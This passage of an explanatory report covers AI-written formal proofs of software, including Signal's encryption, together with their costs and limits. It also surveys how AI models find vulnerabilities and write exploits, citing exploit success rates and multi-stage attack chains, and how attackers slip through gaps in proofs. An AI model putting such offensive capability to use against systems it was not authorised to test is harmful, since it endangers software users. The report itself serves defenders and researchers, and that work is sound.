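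Few people run these programs in the form that Claude verified. Anthropic acknowledges that most people use x86 or ARM processors instead of RISC-V, and link their programs dynamically. Many mistakes in the C code would show up on any processor, so a proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the others. But it isn't a proof about them, because a different compiler produces different instructions and may introduce its own errors.

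### A program on an ordinary Linux computer

Eight days after Anthropic's report, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof to cover, from start to finish, an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and its partner V12 had started the project in mid-September.

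A C program runs start-up code before it reaches the code the programmer wrote. For a simple program on x86 with glibc, start-up involves about ten times as many different instructions as on RISC-V with the smaller library that Anthropic used. For example, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version. The version glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it is optimised for speed.

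The theorem establishes only that every run that reaches the author's code ends in a specified way. The program could still crash during start-up, so this is weaker than proving that it works on Linux. The theorem also assumes the exact processor model in Zellic's test machine, a single thread, static linking, and that requests to the Linux kernel for memory never fail. Even so, the project suggests that the RISC-V results will carry over to ordinary computers, though each proof may take more work.

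### Verifying Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to prove much more about a single piece of software, the messaging app Signal. Many security researchers regard Signal's encryption as a model of good design. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the app's code, and not just its design, keeps messages private.

A small mistake in the code can undo the security of a correct design. Suppose an app replaces its encryption key after every message by putting the old key through a scrambling function that nobody can reverse. A thief who steals the fifth key can calculate the sixth but not the fourth, so earlier messages stay private. If the programmer forgot to delete the old keys, the app would still work normally, but a thief who copied the phone's memory could read every message.

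In AlphaProof Code, an AI agent guided by people writes specifications in Lean. A mathematical model describes what each instruction does on AArch64, the type of processor found in most smartphones. A team of other agents then writes the proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The agents proved four properties:

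- **Handshake secrecy.** When two phones start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on.
- **Authentication.** A message that appears to come from a friend does come from that friend.
- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh secrets.

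Scrambling the old key, as in the example, provides forward secrecy but not post-compromise security, because the thief can scramble the stolen key too. Signal's *Triple Ratchet* therefore also mixes new random secrets into the keys as the two phones exchange messages. The thief doesn't know these secrets, so he can't work out the later keys.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect security guarantees like these to the unmodified code of a widely used encrypted communication program. These guarantees go well beyond the absence of run-time errors, which is what Philipp's agents proved for their protocol software.

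### Two ways of modelling an attacker

The Signal proofs come in two kinds. A *symbolic* proof treats encryption as a locked box that opens only with the right key. The attacker can intercept, copy, swap or resend boxes, but can't pick the lock. A *computational* proof treats messages as strings of ones and zeros and puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, as in the guessing game from the previous section. This kind of proof makes fewer idealised assumptions about encryption but is harder to write.

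EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains which attackers each kind of proof covers. The computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The guarantee against a future quantum computer is narrower. It covers only the secrecy of the handshake, and it comes from a symbolic proof, which uses a more idealised model.

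Like the cryptographic proofs in the previous section, the computational proofs also assume that the basic building blocks are secure.

### What a reader still has to trust

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million lines" without explaining the difference. A person needs to read only the 26,000 lines, to judge whether they describe the right processor and the right idea of privacy.

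At 50 lines a page, that would fill 520 pages, and it is about three times as long as seL4's C code. But other projects can reuse the processor model, and an error that one team finds in it can be corrected for everyone. Someone checking Signal's guarantees in particular can concentrate on the specifications.

One danger is a specification so weak that even a broken program satisfies it. To test for this, the DeepMind team put two past bugs back into copies of the program. The agents then produced machine-checked proofs that each copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is reassuring, but the team tested only two bugs and knew about both beforehand.

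The proofs don't cover the whole Signal app. The team wrote a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's library, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. According to EconoTimes, the proofs leave out other parts of libsignal, including key generation. This matters because even good encryption can't protect messages if an attacker can guess the key. If a faulty phone chose its secret key from only a million possibilities, an attacker testing a million keys a second could try them all in one second, even though the theorems would still be true.

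The project took four weeks. During that time, the agents marked about 1% of the code as needing a closer look from a person.

### What the computing costs

The companies have published more about the size of their proofs than about what each one cost, but the Fermat project allows a rough estimate. Going by the figures in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude wrote about 460 tokens per line of Lean. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would take about 280 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that proof would cost about $2,800, and all 180 million lines from October about $830,000.

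The true figures could be higher, because the Fermat figure counts only the tokens that Claude wrote, and agents also have to read code, error messages and each other's work. They could also be lower, because proofs about machine code are repetitive enough that an agent can write a short program to generate thousands of similar lines.

Checking also takes computing time, because agents run the proof assistant repeatedly as they work. The Fermat team reduced this time by keeping each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. If theorem B relies on theorem A, it needs only A's statement, so an agent can rewrite A's proof without rechecking B.

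### Reusing proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to save work by reusing subroutines that already had proofs. Leip similarly argues that the work put into the proof checker and the processor model is spread over every later project.

Theorem's experiment from February 2026 shows that reuse also makes hard proofs possible. AI models translated 1,276 statements in a program verification textbook from Rocq into Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to the original. Most of the statements depend on earlier ones, and the models never succeeded when they tried to handle a statement together with more than nine others it depended on. The researchers therefore let the models take earlier results as given and work on one new statement at a time. With this help, the models completed 97% of the statements.

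The rest depended on six very difficult statements, which took people about 15 hours to solve. The models then finished the verification. Theorem says this was 350 times faster than doing the verification by hand, but that figure compares the measured 15 hours with Theorem's own estimate that people would have needed two and a half years. The 15 hours also don't include the time it took to build the system.

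The textbook project and the October study save human labour in the same way. Theorem's researchers wrote one program that produces a specification for any translation, and reviewed that program instead of 1,276 specifications. The fuzz tests had a similar role in the October study. This works well for a property that every program should have, such as not crashing, but less well for Signal, where someone had to decide what privacy means for that particular protocol.

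### From 123 libraries to everything else

Press coverage of the October study also includes estimates for much larger jobs. Verifying OpenSSL, the library that handles encryption for a large share of websites, would cost about $220,000. Verifying 95% of the machine code in the Nix package collection, one of the largest collections of open-source software, would cost about $134 million. AI's speed at producing such proofs has reportedly been doubling about every two months.

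If these estimates are roughly right, verification has become much cheaper. At $200,000 a year per expert, the 20 person-years for seL4 would come to $4 million, about 18 times the estimate for OpenSSL, which is a far larger program. The OpenSSL estimate, however, is only for a proof that the program never crashes. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that OpenSSL encrypts anything correctly, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says.

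The figures in this debate don't all have the same standing:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| 20 person-years for seL4 | Work that people did |
| 180 million lines for 239 entry points | A count of finished proofs |
| 6.5 million lines and four weeks for Signal | A finished project |
| 15 hours of human help with the textbook | Work that people did |
| Two and a half person-years to verify the textbook translation by hand | Theorem's estimate |
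| Proving speed doubles every two months | A reported trend, which may not last |
| $220,000 for OpenSSL and $134 million for Nix | Projections |

The trend matters more than either price. If proving speed doubles every two months, it increases 64-fold in a year. If costs fell at the same rate, the $134 million job would cost about $2.1 million a year later. Costs may fall more slowly, because faster proving can also come from running more computers at once, which saves time but not money. The first improvements in a new field are also often the easiest, and methods that work on other programs may fail on the most difficult ones.

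Theorem has a commercial interest in these projections, as does Anthropic, which sells the model that writes the proofs. Both companies gain if customers believe that verification is now affordable. Theorem launched in 2025 with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, as *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) records, and describes its aim as AI that is "as capable at program verification as it is at writing Python". Rocq can check all 180 million lines without anyone having to trust either company, but it can't check the price projections.

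Even an accurate price for the first proof leaves out the cost of repairing it when the software changes. Each of these proofs is about one particular compiled program, so when a programmer adds a feature or switches to a newer compiler, the instructions change and someone has to repair the proof. If 5% of a library's code changed every month and each repair cost 5% of the original price, a year of repairs would cost 60% as much as the first proof. The agents would save money wherever they could reuse unchanged parts of a proof, so the cost of keeping software verified depends heavily on how easily its proofs can be split into reusable parts.

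## Have provers helped anyone find real attacks?

Provers have helped people find real vulnerabilities since at least 2011, and some provers have generated working exploits. Most of their users were researchers and defenders, though. By 2026, AI models were finding thousands of flaws by reading code, without proving anything. An attacker who can already find flaws this way has less use for a better prover.

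### Solvers that write exploits

In *AEG* (2011), Thanassis Avgerinos, Sang Kil Cha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented the first system that could find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it without human help. The system used symbolic execution to search for an input that would trigger a bug and make the program run the attacker's instructions. It limited the number of execution paths it had to explore by considering only inputs that seemed likely to trigger a bug, such as very long ones. On 14 open-source projects, it produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws.

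In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked one another's programs and repaired their own. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company that members of the AEG team had founded. Both Mayhem and the third-placed machine, from the team Shellphish, combined symbolic execution with fuzzing.

*Driller* (Stephens and colleagues, 2016), by members of Shellphish, measured how much a solver adds to a fuzzer that calls on it only when stuck. For example, a program may go no further unless its input starts with a particular 32-bit code. Each random guess has one chance in four billion of being right, while a solver can work the code out from the comparison. On 126 programs from the contest's qualifying round, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, fuzzing alone crashed 68, and the combination crashed 77, nine more than fuzzing alone.

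DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems on real open-source projects with planted vulnerabilities. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Team Atlanta's winning system used a solver alongside fuzzers and language models, but Theori came third with a system built mainly around language models. DARPA's totals don't show how many finds needed a solver.

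Outside the contests, logic-based tools have mostly helped defenders. Pulse-X, the incorrectness logic tool, found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL that Le and colleagues confirmed. In *Kani*, Zech (2026) reports six previously unknown bugs in industrial Rust projects, which engineers found when they went beyond proving that the code never halts with an error and tried to prove that it gives the right answers.

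Another tool, Agni, checked the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. Users can submit small programs to run inside the kernel, and the verifier must first prove that each one is safe, so it is itself a simple prover. Agni turned the verifier's C code into logical formulae and checked whether the verifier's reasoning about values was correct. According to *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier*, this exposed 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions.

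### Proving things about a blockchain

None of those results shows whether an AI model that attempts a proof finds bugs it would otherwise miss. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has some evidence on this. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a mistake can be very expensive because nobody can reverse a payment. Category Labs has been writing Rocq proofs about the riskiest parts of Monad since early 2025. It later asked AI models to look for bugs in some of the same designs and code.

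Monad gains speed by agreeing on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When the network accepts a transaction, the latest balance available for the sender is from three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. If the sender can't pay the processing fee when the transaction is carried out, the software stops processing the block and the chain halts. Monad therefore reserves 10 MON (its currency) in each account for fees and, with a few exceptions, cancels any transaction that would dip into the reserve.

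Category Labs modelled these rules in Rocq and set out to prove that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and people wrote it by hand because AI agents were still poor at Rocq. At that stage there was a design document but no code.

The work soon exposed a flaw in the design, which checked only the sender's balance. Suppose Alice has 10 MON and has authorised a program to move money out of her account. The network accepts a transaction from her, relying on the reserve to cover her fee. Just before it runs, a transaction from Bob makes the program send all 10 MON elsewhere. The check looks only at Bob's balance, so it passes, and Alice can't pay her fee. If the design had gone live, someone controlling both accounts might have been able to halt the chain. Another blockchain, Sui, did halt in May 2026 after a similar failure.

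In June 2026 Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same document, at the model's highest effort setting. It missed this flaw but found a subtler one, which human reviewers had also caught. Its record on the four main bugs was mixed:

| Flaw | Where it was | What exposed it | Opus 4.8's review, without a proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check covers only the sender's balance | Design document | Work on the proof | Missed it |
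| The network accepts some unpayable transactions after a user raises their reserve | Later design document | Work on the proof | Found it |
| The check relies on a balance that parallel processing may change | C++ code | A crash on one test computer | Missed it |
| A routine reads past the end of an array | C++ code | Proof about the code | Missed it, despite a hint |

Several models tried to find the flaw about raised reserves. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in an ordinary review but found it while attempting a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only false bugs until it could read an old proof of a different design, and then it found the real one. But GPT-5.4 found the flaw without a proof in March, and so did Opus 4.8 in June. Newer models may need proofs less, although Category Labs can't rule out that their training data included its earlier discussions of the bug.

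The test computer crashed despite the finished proof because the proof covered a formal model, not the C++ code. Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated reviews. Category Labs then gave it a precise specification in Rocq and asked for a pen-and-paper proof, but the proof it wrote was wrong. When Category Labs asked for a counterexample instead, Opus 4.8 found the bug.

So in this case the specification helped, and the proof wasn't needed. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks the model for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only when the model finds none. Agents that go straight to the proof can spend days trying to prove something false.

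Category Labs acknowledges that it ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. It was also writing about bugs that models miss, so its examples probably make proofs look more useful than a random selection of bugs would.

### Translating an agent toolkit into Lean

A much quicker attempt also found bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the logic of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The model used Lean, and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes, which fixed bugs and *race conditions* (errors that depend on which part of a program acts first).

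Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but warn that a model's translation may not match the code. They cite a benchmark in which AI-written TLA+ descriptions had nearly perfect syntax but scored only about 46% on matching the behaviour of real systems. A wrong translation would invalidate a guarantee, but it does less harm to someone looking for bugs, who can check a suspected bug by running the real program. The result also doesn't show that Lean was necessary, because a plain review might have found the same bugs.

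The prover's contribution to an audit by the security company Trail of Bits is also hard to isolate. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how AI agents built four tools over six months to examine Miden, a system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. One was a Lean model. Together, the tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money. The result Dahlgren attributes specifically to Lean is 95 proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct, which are more useful to defenders than to attackers.

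### What models find by reading code

Models that read code and test their guesses have found far more vulnerabilities than provers have. According to SC Media's *Anthropic: Latest Claude model finds more than 500 vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 serious flaws in open-source software in February 2026 using standard tools. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found five vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, one about 23 years old, with a short script that gave Claude one source file at a time.

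Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. CyberScoop reported that a month later the project had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. At Microsoft, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

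Mythos can also write exploits. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at exploiting each of 50 known vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 trials, or 72.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos started from known crashes, so the test measured how well it turns bugs into exploits, which AEG had needed a solver to do, and not how well it finds them.

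By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had progressed from finding flaws to combining them into attack chains. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five of these chains, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Linux chain let an outsider run code on the machine without its user doing anything.

Some of the totals need qualifying. Help Net Security reports that the model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 findings checked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* discusses the single, low-severity bug that Mythos found in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, but concludes that the results from Firefox and Palo Alto Networks suggest that its capabilities are not overstated. Smaller models can do some of the same work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports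 a test in which all eight models caught a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had showcased, though the testers had given them the relevant piece of code.

The cost of finding bugs with AI is falling quickly. In late May, Lebar (2026) described in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* using AI to look for compiler errors, at a cost that could reach $10,000 in an afternoon. Within days, a new Claude model and working mode had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, though Lebar said this estimate had "very large error bars".

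Real thefts don't always require deep reasoning either. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes the first two known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits. These circuits let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. In both cases the developers had not completed a set-up step properly, a mistake that an AI model can detect when given a very simple prompt. Well-meaning hackers used one exploit to rescue about $1.5 million, and someone used the other to take 5 ETH.

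### Four methods on the same bugs

The best comparison so far is Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published on 2 December 2026. A *logic bug* makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. The café's original program has one because it carries on normally when a customer types −1,000, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss it.

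The researchers chose 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, nine of them in the database SQLite and the rest in software for images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the old code without the repair and compared four methods:

- *Code review.* The model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- *Informal proof.* The model tries to argue that the code is correct, in ordinary mathematical prose and not in Lean or Rocq. If a step fails, it may have found a bug.
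- *Fuzzing.* The model helps a fuzzer by writing checks for it.
- *Symbolic execution.* The model directs a solver-based tool.

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and had three runs for each bug. It succeeded if one of its inputs gave different results in the old and repaired versions of the program (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). In "blind" trials it had to identify which rule the program broke, while in "informed" trials the researchers told it the rule.

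| Method | Found blind (of 21) | Found informed (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs in the symbolic execution row overstates the solver's contribution, because the model found those bugs while reading the code and the engine confirmed only two of them.

With so few bugs, the gap between review and informal proof is too small to mean much in either column. Knowing the rule made a larger difference, raising the score for review from 11 to 20 and for proof from 8 to 21. Similarly, at Category Labs, Opus 4.8 found the bug in the C++ code only after it had a precise specification. A better prover doesn't supply the rule, so defenders have an advantage because they usually know what their program is for, although an attacker can often guess this from the code or the manual.

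Access-control flaws may be hard for the same reason. Suppose a café customer changes the card number in a web address and sees a stranger's balance. The code runs as written, and spotting the flaw requires knowing that customers are allowed to see only their own cards. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, from the vendor Semgrep, tested for this kind of flaw, and Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found.

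Models are getting better at inferring the rule. Using blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of Anthropic's 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. As Antipov (2026) points out in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, part of this improvement may be memory, because newer models recall some of the old bugs. But the models also found 316 other bugs during the tests, and memory can't explain the 127 that were neither known nor fixed.

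### Why a better prover adds less to offence

Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and an AI reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. An attacker, who needs only one flaw, will fail about once in a million searches, while a defender who wants to find all 20 will succeed about that often. If a prover raises the chance for each flaw to 90%, the attacker gains almost nothing because they were already almost certain to succeed, but the defender's chance of finding all 20 rises to about 12%. A defender who can complete a proof that no such flaw remains doesn't have to depend on these odds.

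Most software in 2026 seems closer to this example than to being free of bugs. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. Attackers can already find plenty of bugs in such programs by reading the code, so a prover would mainly save them some time.

The argument fails for a program with only one flaw left, where the prover raises both the attacker's and the defender's chance of finding it from 50% to 90%. An attacker who wants to break into a particular, carefully maintained system may face such a program.

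### Flaws that only a proof might reach

The conclusion would be wrong if proof-guided search regularly found exploitable flaws that reviewers miss, and Anthropic's newest discoveries are the best evidence that it might. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, the same component that Agni had checked. One of them, now fixed, let an ordinary user gain greater control of the computer. According to Antipov, the error had been there since 2020. The verifier had correctly determined that a certain memory address could not be zero, but it wrongly applied this to a 32-bit comparison, even though the last 32 bits of a nonzero 64-bit number can all be zero.

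Claude also tried to prove that the Rust compiler prevents ordinary Rust code from accessing invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has released it, because of a mistake in the compiler that was more than seven years old. Anthropic describes these as bugs, not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, though they could introduce vulnerabilities into code that looks safe.

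These discoveries don't show that only a proof could have found the flaws. Code review also found serious flaws, including one in macOS that let any local user take full control of the computer and another in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's AI scanner found several memory errors in Rust's standard library. Engineers run more than 16,000 Kani checks on that library every time its code changes, though those checks may not have covered the faulty parts.

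Different methods tend to find different bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google uses on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only about 25% of the bugs were the same, although the overlap was nearer 60% in separate experiments. Proof-guided search could also find flaws that both systems miss.

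The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Category Labs mentions this method, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 flaws appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The searches have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. The real number could be higher, because both searches probably find the easy flaws first.

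A fair test would give the same model the same budget to attack well-maintained programs, half the time by review and half by proof, and count only flaws that lead to working exploits. If proof kept finding more of these flaws as models improved, attackers would have a strong reason to want better provers. Newer models found Monad's raised-reserve bug without a proof, which hints that proof's advantage may not last. Cryptography is already a partial exception, because AI's attack on HAWK depended on finding a new symmetry in the mathematics, which searching for programming mistakes would not have revealed.

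## How can attackers still get in after code has been proved secure?

The bug that crashed Category Labs' test computer was in code that its proof didn't cover. Every proof about software has gaps of this kind. It shows that no attack works if certain other things are true, and researchers call those things its *trusted base*. For the café's gift-card program, the full claim would be:

No customer can misuse a transfer if the specification states what the café wants, the code around the program works correctly, the computer behaves like its mathematical model, and the proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

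Even if the theorem is correct, an attacker may find that one of its conditions is false. They can also deceive a member of staff instead of attacking the software.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The café's specification is that a transfer never leaves the friend's balance lower than before, or *b′* ≥ *b*. The repaired program meets it, but so does this one:

> If *n* > 0, *n* ≤ *a* and *b* ≤ 32,767 − *n*, add *n* to *b*. Otherwise do nothing.

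This programmer forgot to take the money off the customer's card. Two customers could keep sending each other £10, and both balances would grow. The old proof still works because no step in it uses the customer's new balance. The café could rule this out by also requiring the total of the two balances to be the same before and after the transfer. Even then, the specification wouldn't require the person making the transfer to own the card that pays for it.

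A proof can't reveal a missing requirement. The café's programmer found the £320 flaw because a step of the proof failed, but a missing requirement adds no steps that could fail. Leaving it out makes the theorem easier to prove, since more programs satisfy the remaining requirements.

A theorem can also be true only because its conditions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI model translated this into Lean and made *x* a natural number without flagging it. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. They also cite a study of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

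### An audit of 161 specifications

People make such mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found them in an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. Each task has an English description and a formal specification written by a person. An AI system has to write its own specification from the English description and prove that it is equivalent to the human one, then write a program and prove that it meets the human specification. In CLEVER's original tests, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

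Sosso and colleagues gave the tasks to three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and let them object if a task looked impossible. The audit found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

In 48 of the 80, the trouble came from the way people write logic in Lean. Some authors wrote "P and Q" where they meant "if P, then Q", and others left out brackets. Suppose the café writes this, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then":

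> the total stays the same ∧ the program refuses the transfer → neither balance changes

The café intends the line to require that the total always stays the same and that a refused transfer changes nothing. But Lean groups ∧ before →, so the line means that *if* the total stays the same and the program refuses the transfer, then neither balance changes. A program that creates money changes the total, so the condition is false and the program passes. Most of the remaining errors were misreadings of the English description.

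Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the bad specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Claude did this 34 times. It happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker, as the café's missing brackets do. Comparing two specifications of the same task exposed more errors, because any difference between them must have a cause. But the comparison fails when no program could satisfy either specification, because the two then count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

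CLEVER's tasks are short exercises, so half is probably too pessimistic for the specification of a system like seL4, which experts worked on for years. But real specifications are much longer. If one line in a thousand contained a serious mistake, the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs would contain about 26.

The agents did better than the human authors. Claude's second run produced a defensible specification for 157 of the 161 tasks, though that count relies largely on Claude's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. So defenders can use AI to check specifications as well as to write proofs, provided they have a clear description of what they want. The English descriptions of 13 tasks allowed more than one reasonable reading.

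### Unproved code around the proof

Even with the right specification, a verified program depends on unverified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. By itself, this theorem covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, but an attacker would send files that no properly working compressor would produce.

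The blogger had a Claude agent test the code with fuzzers and memory checkers, after removing the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up early on code it knew was verified. After 105 million runs in about 19 hours, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code.

The search did find two flaws outside the proved code. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip used that size without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

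The other flaw was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program uses for basic jobs such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them than they could hold. This was the same bug as in the buffer program, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The proofs about lean-zip could not have exposed it because they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

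Earlier studies of verified software also found bugs outside the parts that had been proved. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. The bugs they found in the verified compiler CompCert were in its unverified front end. They found none in its verified optimisation steps after about six years of processor time. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers work together on shared data. They found 16 bugs, with 11 in the unproved code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, 3 in specifications and 2 in verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

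In these cases the proofs held up where they applied, and most of the bugs were at the boundaries of what had been proved. This helps defenders, who have much less code left to examine by other means. It also helps attackers a little, because they can learn from a published proof which parts of a program to skip.

The theorem itself can also contain an unproved assumption, as *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains. SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified 62 processor instructions against the official RISC-V description. One of them, JALR, adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is odd, say 4,001, RISC-V requires a jump to 4,000. SP1 kept 4,001 and then rejected it because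 it wasn't a multiple of 4.

The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded every odd sum. An ordinary set of 64 tests exposed the bug. SP1 failed two, one because of JALR and the other because it had never included the instruction being tested. The bug may have little practical effect, since compilers almost never produce odd jump addresses. Still, anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that the proof covered odd addresses too.

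### What the machine model leaves out

Suppose the café adds a four-digit PIN. The program compares the customer's guess with the real PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. We can easily prove that the program accepts the right PIN and no other. But a thief with an accurate clock can tell how far the comparison got. The thief tries different first digits until the rejection takes slightly longer, then moves on to the second digit. This takes at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000, unless the program locks the card first.

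A leak like this, through something other than the program's output, is called a *side channel*. Power consumption and radio emissions can also leak secrets. The proof doesn't cover the timing leak because most mathematical models of a computer describe what it calculates but not how long it takes.

Researchers can bring some side channels inside the proof by adding them to the model. They rarely count actual seconds, which vary from chip to chip. Instead, they record what the timing depends on, mainly which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it uses. Write *L*(*k*, *x*) for this record when the secret is *k* and the public input is *x*. The new requirement is:

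> For every *k₁*, *k₂* and *x*: *L*(*k₁*, *x*) = *L*(*k₂*, *x*).

If this is true, someone who sees the whole record learns nothing about the secret. The café's PIN check fails the test. When the guess is 4000, the program makes two comparisons if the PIN is 4821 but only one if it is 7350. The programmer can fix this by having the program always compare all four digits and combine the results at the end. The record is then the same for every PIN, apart from the final yes or no, which the customer sees anyway. Cryptographers call code like this *constant-time*.

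*Speculative execution* is harder to include. When a modern processor reaches a branch, it often predicts which way the program will go and runs ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it throws away the results, but the data it fetched stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out what the processor fetched by measuring which addresses load quickly. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that use this effect to read memory that should be out of reach.

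For example, the café's program might check that a card number is valid before looking up the balance. A prover could show that the program never reads outside its table of balances. But the processor might wrongly predict that an invalid number will pass the check, read a secret stored beyond the table, and leave a trace of it in the cache. The usual model doesn't include that read, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

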